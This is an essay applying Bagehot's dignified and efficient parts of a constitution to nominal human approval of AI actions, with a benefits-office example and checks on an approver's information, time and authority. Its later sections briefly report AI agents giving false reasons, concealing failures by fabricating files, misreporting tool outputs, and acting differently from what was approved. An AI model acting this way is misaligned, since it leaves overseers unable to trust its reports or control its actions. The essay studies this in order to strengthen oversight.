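# Bagehot's dignified and efficient parts of the constitution, applied to nominal human approval of AI actions

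## Bagehot's two parts of a constitution and the human approval of AI actions

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the English journalist Walter Bagehot divided the institutions of government into dignified parts, which win people's loyalty, and efficient parts, which do the governing. He was writing about Queen Victoria and her ministers, but the distinction is also relevant to human approval of AI actions. Many AI systems propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. Often that person lacks the information, time or authority to refuse. The approval may still reassure the people the action affects. Bagehot's distinction helps separate the question of whether approval reassures people from the question of whether it ever stops a bad action.

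### Bagehot's argument

Bagehot (1826–1877) worked in his family's bank and then edited *The Economist* until his death. He first published *The English Constitution* as a series of magazine essays, and in the introduction to its second edition he warned that it described the constitution as it stood in 1865 and 1866. In *The Republican Monarchy Revisited* (2002), the constitutional lawyer Adam Tomkins calls it one of the two outstanding British works on the constitution from the nineteenth century, and the one that political scientists and journalists revere most.

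In *The Cabinet*, his opening chapter, Bagehot argued that the two accounts of English government that dominated the literature of the time were erroneous. According to the first, England kept legislative, executive and judicial power in separate hands, and no holder could interfere with another's work. According to the second, king, lords and commons shared sovereignty, the state could act only if all three agreed, and the faults of each cancelled out the faults of the others. Bagehot thought these accounts survived because each generation describes its government in inherited words, even after the facts have changed.

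The theory of balance is the more relevant of the two to AI, because it assumed that anyone whose agreement was required had a real share of power. Bagehot did not accept this, and wanted to know who decided in practice, regardless of whose agreement the rules required.

Bagehot argued that any successful constitution must first gain authority and then use it. The dignified parts gain authority and are "those which excite and preserve the reverence of the population". The efficient parts of a constitution are "those by which it, in fact, works and rules". "Efficient" here means producing the effects of government, not being economical or fast. Bagehot added that nobody could separate the two kinds of part with complete precision, and he sometimes ranked one institution on both scales. For example, he ranked the House of Commons below the House of Lords as a dignified institution but above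 it as an efficient one.

Bagehot argued that the dignified parts of a constitution are useful because they win the loyalty that makes people obey the government. He wrote that they "raise the army, though they do not win the battle". The government would still depend on them for that loyalty even if a simpler arrangement would do all their definite work better. Some practical people of the time held that an office had no value if it did no business, or if a simpler machine could do that business just as well. Defenders of the old offices replied that these did important business. Bagehot thought both sides were wrong, because both judged an office by the business it did.

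Tomkins reads Bagehot's distinction between dignified and efficient parts as a way of capturing the gap between formal and actual power. The law went on treating British government as the Crown's long after ministers had taken over most of the work. That gap shows that an office is not efficient. To call the office dignified, one must also show that it wins loyalty that somebody else can then use.

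Bagehot gave two reasons why an office without much power could win loyalty. The first was that most people, in his view, were incurious about the practical ends of government and easily moved by theatre. The second was habit. He wrote that even the most intellectual people act largely from what they are used to, so they obey an old institution, while a new one would have to earn their obedience. The argument from habit does not depend on contempt for the public, and it is the one that could plausibly carry over to AI, because people are used to decisions that bear an official's name.

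Bagehot placed the Queen at the head of the dignified part and the Prime Minister at the head of the efficient part. The Cabinet, a committee of senior ministers drawn from Parliament and dependent on its confidence, runs the executive. It joins the people who make the laws to those who carry them out, and Bagehot called this near-fusion of legislative and executive power the "efficient secret" of the constitution.

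### Approval steps

An approval step is a point at which an AI system's proposed action formally needs a human's consent before it takes effect. The approver is the person whose consent the step requires. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define the underlying idea causally: a human is "in the loop" of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution. They compare such a person to a gate. A person who can only interrupt the process is more like a switch, since the process runs to its end unless that person acts.

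A computer that needs someone's approval before it acts will not act if that person does nothing, whereas one that gives the person a limited time to veto will go ahead. Baum and Laux argue that these two arrangements differ in kind, and only the first is an approval step. An older scale of automation levels puts them next to each other, as though the second only gave the machine slightly more freedom.

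Approval steps occur in very different settings:

- **A coding agent asks to run a command.** In the manual mode of Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, a prompt shows the command and asks whether to proceed. The user can agree, refuse, agree and stop further questions about similar commands, or switch to a mode in which an automatic classifier does the reviewing.
- **An official signs a benefit decision.** The system drafts the decision or scores the applicant, and the official's signature gives the result legal effect.
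- **An officer confirms a target.** The system nominates a person or a place, and an attack needs the officer's confirmation.

The stakes and the approvers differ greatly across these settings. A programmer usually approves actions on their own behalf and can watch the results. A benefits official or a military officer approves actions that fall on other people, who seldom see how the approval came about. Public acceptance therefore matters more for the official and the officer.

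### Nominal approval

An approval is nominal when the approver lacks the information, time or authority to refuse. Any one of these deficits is enough.

Approvers lack information when they can see a proposal but not the grounds for it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes documented cases from armed conflicts in which officers approved a targeting system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds. The officers mainly confirmed one demographic characteristic, and did not examine or understand how the system had classified the person. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can see what is happening in the loop without relying on the system.

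The same cases also show a lack of time, which can arise in much quieter workplaces too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks approval of every decision as the strongest form of human control and also the slowest. As the number of decisions grows, approval becomes rubber-stamping, and giving approvers more information does not help if they have no time to read it.

Authority is harder to observe, because the approver nearly always has a formal right to refuse, and what matters is whether they can use it. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approvers must know that they may override the system, and overriding must not damage their careers in an organisation that counts cases processed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to pick out possible fraud, and officials kept the theoretical authority to review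 individual files. In practice, as Niu recounts in *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), the algorithm's label created a presumption of guilt that the administration made impossible to overcome.

The definition depends on whether the approver is able to refuse. A long run of approvals does not by itself prove that the approver lacks this ability, because a careful approver will nearly always agree with a system that is nearly always right. Baum and Laux similarly argue that the presence of people who watch a process and choose not to intervene matters if they would have stopped a defective output. Effective oversight is therefore human supervision that changes what the system does when the system is wrong.

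A mandatory signature does not guarantee this. Baum and Laux hold that a person who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgement, is not an overseer. An overseer must be prepared for the task and able to intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on their distinction and also concludes that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

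Bagehot describes a political office like this in *The Cabinet*, that of the US presidential elector. The founders meant the members of the Electoral College to choose a president by their own judgement, but by the 1860s, in Bagehot's account, they voted for the candidate the voters had already picked. He called such an elector "a messenger" and said the real decision was the voters'. No president could take office without the electors' votes, but the electors no longer decided anything. Bagehot does not suggest that they inspired reverence. An office can evidently lose its efficient function without gaining a dignified one, and the same could happen to an approval step.

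Even so, there is reason to suspect that some approval steps exist partly to create confidence. *Humanwashing* (2026) observes that AI developers commonly answer public concern by promising a human in the loop, but rarely explain how that human's input will be meaningful. Some regulations have also exempted systems in which a human plays a role, which gave organisations an incentive to mention the human and say no more. Empty approval steps can also result from mistakes made in good faith. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and colleagues, 2023) describes how policymakers can notice something an algorithm does badly and add a human to make up for it, without asking how the two will work together.

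### What the comparison adds

No established doctrine treats the human approval of AI actions as a dignified office. The comparison draws on constitutional writing and on separate work about human oversight from law, computer science and the study of automation. The nearest argument is Niu's, which uses Chinese emperors and does not cite Bagehot. Niu separates *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process information and so to govern. Under the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document that reached the throne. Only the emperor could approve the reply, in red ink, but there were far too many documents for one person to think through, so the secretaries' draft in effect became the decision. Niu sees the same thing happening wherever a human signs what an AI system has drafted.

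Niu is mainly concerned with where control goes when a ruler can no longer check the documents that arrive for signature, which in Bagehot's terms is a question about the efficient part. Bagehot's definition of the dignified part raises a second question, whether the signature itself creates trust that the rest of the system relies on. If it does, removing an empty approval step could do harm by reducing that trust, even though no decision would change. The same trust could also protect a bad system from complaint.

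### A running example

In an invented benefits office, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, an AI system proposes 1,200 decisions a day. A single officer must sign every decision before it takes effect, and has six hours a day for review. Reading a file properly takes four minutes.

Six hours leaves the officer eighteen seconds for each decision, slightly less than the twenty seconds in the targeting cases. An officer who read each file properly would finish 90 a day, or 7.5% of the total, and would have no time for the other 1,110. Reading every file properly would take 80 hours of work a day, so the office would need fourteen officers instead of one.

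The approval is therefore nominal for lack of time alone, however diligent the officer is. The numbers do not reveal what the officer can see on the screen, or what happens to an officer who refuses too often. Nor do they answer the two questions that Bagehot's distinction raises about the signature:

1. Does it win acceptance, so that applicants and the public go along with decisions they would otherwise resist?
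2. Does it change outcomes, so that some of the 1,200 decisions turn out differently because the officer had to sign them?

The answers could easily differ. An applicant who sees an officer's name at the bottom of a letter does not know that the officer spent only eighteen seconds on the decision, and may accept it even though nobody has checked it.

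## Deciding what kind of office an approval step is

The benefits officer's signature might win acceptance, change outcomes, do both or do neither. Bagehot faced a similar puzzle with Queen Victoria, in whose name ministers governed. *The Monarchy*, the chapter of *The English Constitution* about her office, describes her public dignity, a veto that had lapsed, the routine signing of papers, and a private influence over ministers. These four are easy to confuse, and Bagehot did not set them out as a list, but he judged them very differently. A person who approves an AI system's actions may have any one of them without the others.

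### The Queen's dignity, veto and influence

Bagehot opened the chapter by claiming that without the Queen the English government of the day would "fail and pass away". His main reason was that people find a monarchy easy to understand. Anyone can picture one person deciding, whereas parties, assemblies and constitutions are complicated. He also thought the Crown was a disguise that let the real rulers change without most people noticing.

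Both arguments carry over to AI fairly well. An applicant can picture an officer reading a file more easily than a statistical model scoring it. An office can also hand its decisions to an AI system and keep the same signature on its letters. Bagehot thought this kind of dignity needed privacy, and that a parliamentary committee on the Queen would end her charm: "We must not let in daylight upon magic." An organisation that relies on a human signature to reassure people has a similar reason not to publish how many seconds each signature takes.

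In the popular theory of the royal veto, the sovereign was a third lawmaker who could reject bills as the House of Lords could. Bagehot replied that the Queen would have to sign "her own death-warrant" if both Houses sent it to her. The counterpart of this veto in AI approval is a working reject button that nobody in the organisation expects the approver to press.

Unlike the royal veto, an approver's power to refuse usually lapses without a good reason. The veto lapsed under a constitutional convention, and Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words* (2021) explains that conventions concern what should happen as well as what usually does. Tomkins likewise treats them as binding rules. The reason for this convention is that elected politicians should make the law. An approver usually just runs out of time or gets used to agreeing, without anyone having decided that the AI system should prevail.

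The Queen's influence interested Bagehot most. He held that a constitutional sovereign has "the right to be consulted, the right to encourage, the right to warn", and that a wise one would want no others. The minister stays responsible and makes the decision. The sovereign does not oppose it, but can say why it is a mistake and what happened when an earlier government tried the same thing. Bagehot thought this worked partly because sovereigns outlast ministers, and partly because ministers cannot brush aside a superior as they would a subordinate. Lord Chatham, who was imperious with other people, used to kneel at George III's bedside while they did business, and Bagehot observed that nobody can argue on their knees. The sovereign also had to hear of a decision while it could still change, as the Queen had demanded of Lord Palmerston in a memorandum.

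An approver can have this sort of influence without blocking anything. Suppose the benefits officer notices that the system keeps misreading one kind of payslip and tells the team that maintains it. The team could then fix the error for thousands of later decisions. But a comment typed into a form may reach nobody, whereas a minister had to answer the sovereign in person. An approver who is in awe of the system is also less like the king than like Chatham, who was in awe of him.

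Bagehot doubted that many sovereigns would use the three rights well, since they would have to work as hard as their ministers and nothing compelled them to. Tomkins is more sceptical, pointing out that the formula leaves out what follows from a warning. The Queen and the Prime Minister also met in such secrecy that outsiders could not tell whether their meetings were a dignified diversion or an efficient part of government.

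### Routine signing

The Queen also had to sign many formal papers that involved no question of policy. Bagehot thought any clerk could have signed them just as well. George III used to read one class of these documents before signing, until Lord Thurlow, his Lord Chancellor, told him it was nonsense to look at them because he could not understand them. Army commissions were the worst case. Until a few years before Bagehot wrote, the Queen signed all of them, and she still signed the new ones. Thousands were overdue, and some men received theirs years after leaving the army.

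Later heads of government had the same trouble. In *The power of the Prime Minister*, Blick and Jones quote Harold Wilson, Prime Minister in the 1960s and 1970s, who had seen American presidents "badgered" for signatures in the lift and supposed that they signed more or less by reflex. A programmer who approves a coding agent's forty-first harmless command in an hour is doing much the same.

Thurlow's remark is a useful warning that reading papers is not enough to review them. George III had time to read the papers and did so, but he could not judge them. An organisation that gives its approvers more time per file, without making the files intelligible to them, may only put them in the same position.

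Bagehot then set these labours aside, denying that the sovereign "acquires his authority" through them, whether for good or for evil. This denial is the strongest objection in his text to calling every empty signature dignified. If an office became dignified by doing nothing of substance, signing commissions would have been among the most dignified things the Queen did, but Bagehot called it "slavish labour". Her dignity came from what people saw or read about, such as a royal wedding or the daily notices of the Court.

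The objection is limited because Bagehot denied only that signing gave authority to the person who signed. He did not ask whether the Queen's name gave authority to the paper, and a young officer may well have valued a commission because it bore her name. An official's signature could likewise give authority to a benefit letter, because the public already trusts officials. Someone would have to show that it does, and the fact that the signature is a formality is not evidence either way.

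Routine signing can also delay decisions, as the late commissions show. If the AI system in the benefits office began to propose 1,500 decisions a day and the officer still spent eighteen seconds on each, 300 would go unsigned every day. After twenty working days 6,000 applicants would be waiting, and clearing them would take five full days of signing. The officer could avoid the backlog only by cutting the time per decision to about fourteen seconds.

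### The removal test

Bagehot tried to find out what England owed to the Queen by imagining how the country would manage without her. He pictured a government made up of only a House of Commons and a Cabinet, in which the Commons elected the Prime Minister by a simple vote, as railway shareholders choose a director. He then compared this arrangement with the real one at the start of a ministry and during its life, and left the end of a ministry for later because it was too complex to treat in the same chapter.

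Whether the Queen made a difference to the choice of prime minister depended on the state of the parties. If one party had a majority and agreed on its leader, she made none, because the Commons would have chosen the same person. If the largest party was divided, or if three parties shared the House, the sovereign could have a real choice. An unusually discerning monarch might then choose better than the politicians, and a prejudiced one would choose worse. The test is therefore more informative when applied to each kind of case separately. A benefits officer might make no difference to 1,150 plain decisions a day and a large difference to 50 doubtful ones, and an average over all 1,200 would nearly hide that difference.

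Bagehot also insisted on judging the office by the people likely to fill it. He thought a line of gifted and industrious monarchs would be very useful, but he saw no reason to expect one, and he thought an ordinary idle king would be a "cipher". An approval step should likewise be judged by what a tired officer does with the file in eighteen seconds, rather than by what an ideal officer would do with it.

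Removing an office can also change how other people behave. Bagehot warned that if Parliament thought finding a government was the sovereign's business, it would not find one itself. Similarly, the team that builds an AI system may test it less carefully because a human signs every decision. In that case, removing the signature could improve the system's proposals, provided the team knew nobody would check them.

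Sometimes an office lapses for a while, and people can observe the effect instead of imagining it. Bagehot had just argued that England needed the Queen as the head of its society. Yet he noted that when the Court almost vanished from London society for a time after Prince Albert died, parties and conversation continued much as before: "The queen bee was taken away, but the hive went on." Similarly, if an approver falls ill, or a software fault lets a day's decisions through unsigned, an organisation can compare those decisions with the usual ones.

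### A rule for sorting approval steps

Bagehot's comparison suggests a rule, although he never stated one. It requires separate observations of outcomes and of acceptance.

- If removing the step would change outcomes, the step is efficient.
- If removing it would change only acceptance, the step is dignified.
- If removing it would change neither, the step is a formality.

A step whose removal would change both is partly efficient and partly dignified. Bagehot allowed for this, since he did not think the parts of a constitution could be separated exactly.

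An office can be efficient in Bagehot's sense and still do harm. In his account, George III changed a great deal, mostly for the worse. An officer who rejected six of the system's sound benefit decisions every day would make the approval step efficient, but this would not be effective oversight.

Applied to the benefits office, the rule gives four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | If the office dropped the signature | Evidence the verdict needs |
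|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Some of the 1,200 decisions would differ | Decisions that the officer changed and nobody else would have changed, or proposals that were better because the officer would see them |
| Dignified | The decisions would be the same, but people would resist or distrust them more | A difference in complaints, appeals or trust between otherwise similar applicants with signed and unsigned letters |
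| Partly each | Both would change | Both kinds of evidence |
| Formality | Neither would change | A search for both effects that was thorough enough to find them |

The facts of the example do not settle what kind of office the approval step is. Eighteen seconds is too short to read a file, but it may be long enough to notice a payment with an extra zero. Suppose the officer changes six decisions a day, which gives a refusal rate (the share of proposals that the approver rejects or changes) of 0.5%. If four of those changes correct a misspelt street name and the payments department would have caught the other two, the signature has had almost no effect on outcomes. A measured catch rate would be better evidence than the review time or the refusal rate.

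Calling the approval step dignified requires evidence about applicants, which the officer's records cannot provide. Calling it a formality is hard to justify, because that requires showing that the step neither reassures people nor changes the outcome. "Formality" is a more natural verdict when a programmer working alone approves a coding agent's commands. There is usually no public to reassure, so the approval prompt is useful only if it changes what the agent does.

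### How an office changes while looking the same

In *The Cabinet*, Bagehot compared an old constitution to an old man who still wears the fashions of his youth. He looks the same, but what people do not see "is wholly altered". Royal assent, the monarch's agreement to a bill, is a good example.

The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007) dates the last refusal of royal assent to 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill for settling the militia in Scotland. The Open University's *What is Royal Assent?* gives 1707. *Braking the law* (Evans, 2020) explains that the years differ because the new year then began on 25 March, after the refusal. The date was 11 March 1708 in modern reckoning. According to Wikipedia's *Scottish Militia Bill*, a French fleet carrying supporters of the exiled Stuart line had appeared on its way to Scotland, and Anne's ministers feared that the new militia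 would be disloyal. She refused on their advice. Anne therefore probably did not overrule her government, and Evans doubts that she really defied Parliament.

The outward form survived. According to UK Parliament's *Royal Assent*, the monarch still has the right to refuse assent, but giving it is a formality. The monarch signs a document announcing the assent, not the bill itself, and the University of Sydney's *Constitutional monarchy and royal assent for government bills* (2019) describes this as part of a head of state's normal paperwork. The old procedure had a polite formula for refusal, which MDWiki's *Scottish Militia Bill* translates as "The Queen will consider it", but Evans argues that today's procedure has no point at which anybody could veto a bill.

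An approval step could easily change in the same way, while the applicant's letter looks the same as before. Approvers first stop refusing. A later screen redesign adds a button that approves a whole page at once, or moves the reject button into a menu, and few people object because few were rejecting anything.

However, disuse alone does not prove that a power no longer exists. Craig (2019), in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*, reports that most scholars think ministers could still advise a refusal, though others hold that the monarch must assent whatever ministers say. In 1980 the British government prepared to advise the Queen to refuse a bill from New South Wales, and the state let the bill lapse to avoid a formal refusal, so the veto changed the outcome without being used. Craig cites a comparison of such reserve powers to a fire extinguisher, which may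 never be used but is there in an emergency. Evans thinks this defence fails after three centuries without a refusal, at least for bills passed at Westminster.

The same uncertainty applies to a benefits officer who has refused nothing for a year. The system's builders may be careful because the officer could refuse, or the officer may have lost the power to refuse without anyone noticing. An attempted refusal would help to show which. Bagehot recalls that when the Queen tried to create peers for life, the House of Lords told her that the power had ceased through long disuse.

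Richard Crossman, a Labour politician who later became a minister, argued in 1963 that the same change had overtaken the Cabinet, which Bagehot had put at the centre of the efficient constitution. His argument appeared in an introduction to a new edition of Bagehot's book. (Tomkins dates the edition to 1967, but Maude (1963), in *Bagehot Revised*, reviewed it in April 1963.) As Maude summarises it, first the House of Commons and then the Cabinet lost its efficient function and joined the monarchy and the Lords among the dignified parts. Mass parties had replaced independent members, and Cabinet government had become government by the Prime Minister. The University of Warwick's *Democracy, The Cult of Personality and Mass Media* records one of Crossman's examples. Harold Macmillan dismissed a third of his Cabinet with only two hours' notice, which Crossman saw as the behaviour of "a master"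 rather than a first among equals.

If Crossman was right, even able and well-informed people who meet regularly can lose the power to decide. Maude gave a reason to doubt this. He objected that Crossman never showed convincingly where the power had gone, since he named the party machines, the party leaders, the civil service and the Prime Minister in turn. Likewise, anyone who calls an AI approval step merely dignified should be able to say who or what makes the decision instead.

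Blick and Jones add that people have made Crossman's claim about nearly every strong Prime Minister since the eighteenth century. An ally of Robert Walpole, usually counted as the first Prime Minister, described the Cabinet as "ciphers" who signed whatever Walpole dictated. Blick and Jones think a Prime Minister's dominance rises and falls with circumstances. They also show that counting meetings proves little. The full Cabinet met 93 times in 1921 under David Lloyd George and 59 times in 1923 under two successors, yet people who saw both governments at work found Lloyd George's more domineering. A log of 1,200 approvals a day is similarly weak evidence of who decided.

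### Objections to Bagehot

Bagehot's theory of dignity rests partly on contempt for the public. In *The Cabinet* he called the lower and middle classes "narrow-minded, unintelligent, incurious", and told doubters to try their ideas on the housemaid and the footman. A historian writing in Liberty Fund's *Bagehot’s Defense of the English Constitution* concedes that his views on human nature were reprehensible, but sets them in a time when Parliament was about to give the vote to poor men in the towns, many of whom could not read, and the European revolutions of 1848 were a recent memory. This context explains why Bagehot valued deference so highly, but does not show that he was right about the public.

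The comparison with AI does not depend on Bagehot's view that the public is dazzled by theatre. Applicants trust an officer's signature because they reasonably assume that the person who signed a decision has looked at it. That trust rests on a belief about facts, so a single newspaper report about the eighteen seconds could destroy it. Bagehot defended disguise on the ground that most people could not understand how they were governed. A misleading signature is harder to excuse, because applicants could understand that nobody had read their file.

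The other objection is that Bagehot may have been wrong about his own country. Tomkins finds that none of Bagehot's arguments for monarchy holds today, and doubts whether they held in the 1860s. Bagehot had no measurements of loyalty and relied on signs such as the public's enthusiasm for a royal wedding. He also wrote that under the first two Georges religious loyalty "altogether ceased to support the Crown", yet parliamentary government survived both reigns. According to Maude, Crossman thought the book was out of date almost before anyone could review it, because the Reform Act of 1867 brought in mass voting and mass parties.

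Even so, these critics kept the distinction. In a part of his introduction reprinted as *Prime Ministerial Government* (1985), Crossman wrote that it correctly explained how the Commons and the Cabinet were related between 1832 and 1867. Tomkins sees considerable analytic force in the distinction. It remains useful to ask separately what wins people's consent and what makes the decisions. Bagehot's belief that an impressive office was winning consent is much less secure. Whether an approval step wins consent has to be tested on the people who receive the decisions.

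## Checking that the approver has the information, time and authority to refuse

In August 1850 Queen Victoria had much the same difficulty as many people who now approve the actions of AI systems. Britain conducted its foreign policy in her name, but Lord Palmerston, the Foreign Secretary, often failed to tell her what he was doing in time for her to object. On 12 August she wrote to the Prime Minister, Lord John Russell, to explain what she expected of Palmerston. Russell passed the letter on. He later read its demands to the House of Commons on 3 February 1852, the day for which The Spectator lists the explanations of Palmerston's dismissal. Bagehot called the reading "a most instructive breach of etiquette" and reprinted the demands in *The Monarchy*. In the Standard Ebooks text, the ones that concern her approval are these:

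- Palmerston must state distinctly what he proposes in each case, and keep her informed of his dealings with foreign ministers before he takes important decisions.
- He must send her drafts early enough for her to study them before they have to go out.
- He must not arbitrarily alter a measure once she has agreed to it.
- If he does, she may use her constitutional right to dismiss him.

These demands cover the information, time and authority an approver needs to refuse. They also require that the action taken be the one approved.

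Palmerston promised the next day to comply. He explained that he had been too busy to send some despatches on promptly, and that his office had gradually stopped making early copies as its business grew. The Queen had lost part of her power to object largely because his office had too few copyists. Palmerston said he would revive the practice of making early copies, but that Russell might have to allow him another clerk or two.

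The promise lasted less than two months. In September, workers at a London brewery mobbed General Haynau, an Austrian notorious for his cruelty in Hungary, and Palmerston drafted a reply to the Austrian envoy's complaint. When the Queen asked him to change it, he told her he had already sent it. Russell, the Prime Minister, insisted that he replace the note with one that left out the offending passage, and Palmerston gave way after threatening to resign. The Queen's objection took effect only because Russell supported it and a diplomatic note can be replaced. An approver who learns of a deleted database or an air strike afterwards cannot reverse it that way.

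### The same conditions in recent theories

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
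- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which exhaustion or a very dull job may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting needs.

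The Queen's demand for information corresponds to epistemic access. Her demands for authority and faithful execution correspond to causal power. Too little time can reduce both access and power. Her memorandum does not mention self-control or intentions because she was listing what a minister owed her, not what she owed the country. Bagehot addressed these when he doubted that many sovereigns would work hard enough to use their rights.

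Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They argue that to monitor a system, a person must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person must be capable of acting, which includes having permission, skill and willingness, and a workable action must be available.

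The difference between the two theories matters to an inspector because an officer could satisfy every condition in the 2024 theory and still miss a well-hidden error. Checking the conditions can therefore show that an approval is nominal, but not that it stops bad actions.

### Information

Approvers need evidence that could show a proposal is wrong. The main check is whether everything on their screen comes from the system that made the proposal.

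Suppose the benefits system misreads a payslip and records a monthly income of 1,540 instead of 1,450. If the officer's screen shows only the recorded income, the rule that applies and a recommendation to refuse, the officer can't see the error because all three are consistent. Showing the payslip as well would give the officer a chance to notice it. An explanation of the recommendation from the system would not help, since it would start from the same wrong number.

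AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, make this problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues review work in which agents gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones, or concealed failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. They also cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. An approver who has only the agent's report may in effect be judging how well the agent writes.

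Having the evidence is not enough, as the distinctions in Gaube and colleagues' work show. The payslip may be available on page nine of a file, but the officer will not notice it if they have no time to open the file. Or the officer may see the payslip without knowing that it includes a one-off bonus, which the rules tell officials to ignore. George III was in this second position, according to Lord Thurlow, when he read papers he could not understand.

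The order in which approvers see things also matters. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high predicted risk that a defendant will reoffend. The score anchors the judge, who becomes more alert to facts that agree with it and more likely to reach the same conclusion. Similarly, an officer who sees the recommendation "refuse" at the top of a file reads the rest differently than they would without it.

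An inspector can check all this without watching anyone work. The inspector takes some decisions that later turned out to be wrong, opens the screens the approver had at the time, and looks for anything that conflicted with the proposal. If there was nothing, even an excellent approver with plenty of time would have had no grounds to refuse.

### Time

The benefits officer has 18 seconds for each of the day's 1,200 files, or enough time to read 90 of them at four minutes each. How useful those readings are depends on how the officer chooses the files. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, there are 24 errors a day. An officer who reads 90 files at random and never misses an error will catch 1.8 of them a day on average and let about 22 through. Random reading therefore stops few individual errors, but over twenty working days the officer will find around 36, which may be enough to reveal a recurring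 fault in the system.

The officer could instead glance at every file and read the suspicious ones. At five seconds each, the glances would take 100 minutes and leave time to read 65 files. This is better than reading files at random only if wrong decisions look odd at a glance. Having the AI system pick out the doubtful files would save those 100 minutes, but it would miss any error the system was confident about.

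In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science twenty minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline marks, or on the kinds of answer that the AI marked badly. The workshops were about how people experienced the task, so they do not show that the selective methods caught more errors.

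In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In many states a doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators told the reporters that they expected the review to include examining the patient's records. The Becker's article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's account that submitting fifty denials took ten seconds.

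An average review time can mislead, because a reviewer might rush through most cases and spend a long time on a few. The benefits officer could sign 1,150 plain decisions in two seconds each and still have more than six minutes for each of the 50 doubtful ones, with the same 18-second average. But the Cigna average is too low for this to matter much. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took 100 hours. If the doctors had spent all of that time reading claims for four minutes each, they would have read 1,500, or 0.5%.

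Cigna disputed the report. It said that its PxDx system matched codes by a simple method that was not AI, and that claims were reviewed after patients had been treated. Even if PxDx does not use AI, the case is evidence about how fast professionals will sign what a computer has sorted. Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the responsible House committee, also wrote a letter in response to the reporting. According to ProPublica, she was concerned that about 80% of appealed denials of another kind were overturned, which she thought might mean that Cigna's customers were paying for care their contracts covered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials of that kind could be much lower.

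In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published the best-known report of twenty-second approvals in war. It quoted unnamed intelligence officers on a system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they used the twenty seconds mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict on how carefully people checked each target, which an inspector would want to establish. Records of what each officer opened, and for how long, would do much to resolve the conflict.

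### Authority

The Queen had a right to dismiss Palmerston, but using it would have been risky. A week before she wrote her memorandum, Lord Clarendon, who had been eager to see Palmerston go, warned Prince Albert that Palmerston might become leader of the Radicals if dismissed. Russell waited until December 1851 to remove him. Two months later Palmerston carried an amendment against Russell's government, which then resigned.

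Approvers usually have much less power than a prime minister, and refusing can seriously harm them too. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting in an office that ignores objections. They distinguish these from real options that are merely unattractive. By this standard, a working reject button is a real option even if pressing it damages the approver's career. The approver has causal power, but the organisation has weakened their intention to use it.

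An organisation can discourage refusal without threatening anyone. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a bad output through because they doubt they could justify the override. They also describe a conflict of roles in hiring, where one manager must both correct unfair rankings and invite only the best candidates. If correcting the ranking means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the manager will fail at one of the two jobs.

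In the benefits office, requiring a ten-minute report for each refusal would be enough to discourage officers from refusing. One report takes as long as 33 signatures. An officer who refused 12 decisions a day, or 1%, would spend two hours on reports, and the time for each file would fall from 18 seconds to 12.

An inspector should therefore check what happened after approvers refused, including how many refusals a manager reversed, whether the manager gave a reason, and whether the people who refused most often still do the job. Comparing the number of clicks needed to approve and to refuse is quick and often revealing. If nobody has refused anything, the inspector can ask approvers what they would do about a bad proposal and whom they would have to tell.

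An approval can be more than nominal even if someone can overrule the approver. The final decision may simply lie with a manager, whose information, time and authority then need the same check. Problems arise when each person relies on the other. When Gaube and colleagues tried their method on a hiring process, they wrote down who did what and found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, and that it could easily end up being done by neither.

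### Approving one action and getting another

The Queen demanded that nobody alter a measure after she had agreed to it. This is separate from whether she could refuse, but an approver of AI actions needs the same guarantee, because if the system may do something else after the approver agrees, the approver's consent does not control the outcome.

The simplest failure is that the description doesn't match the action. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers tend to treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. But agents can call a tool with the wrong settings or misreport what it returned. A developer who approves "remove temporary files" based on that phrase alone has not approved the list of files the command will delete.

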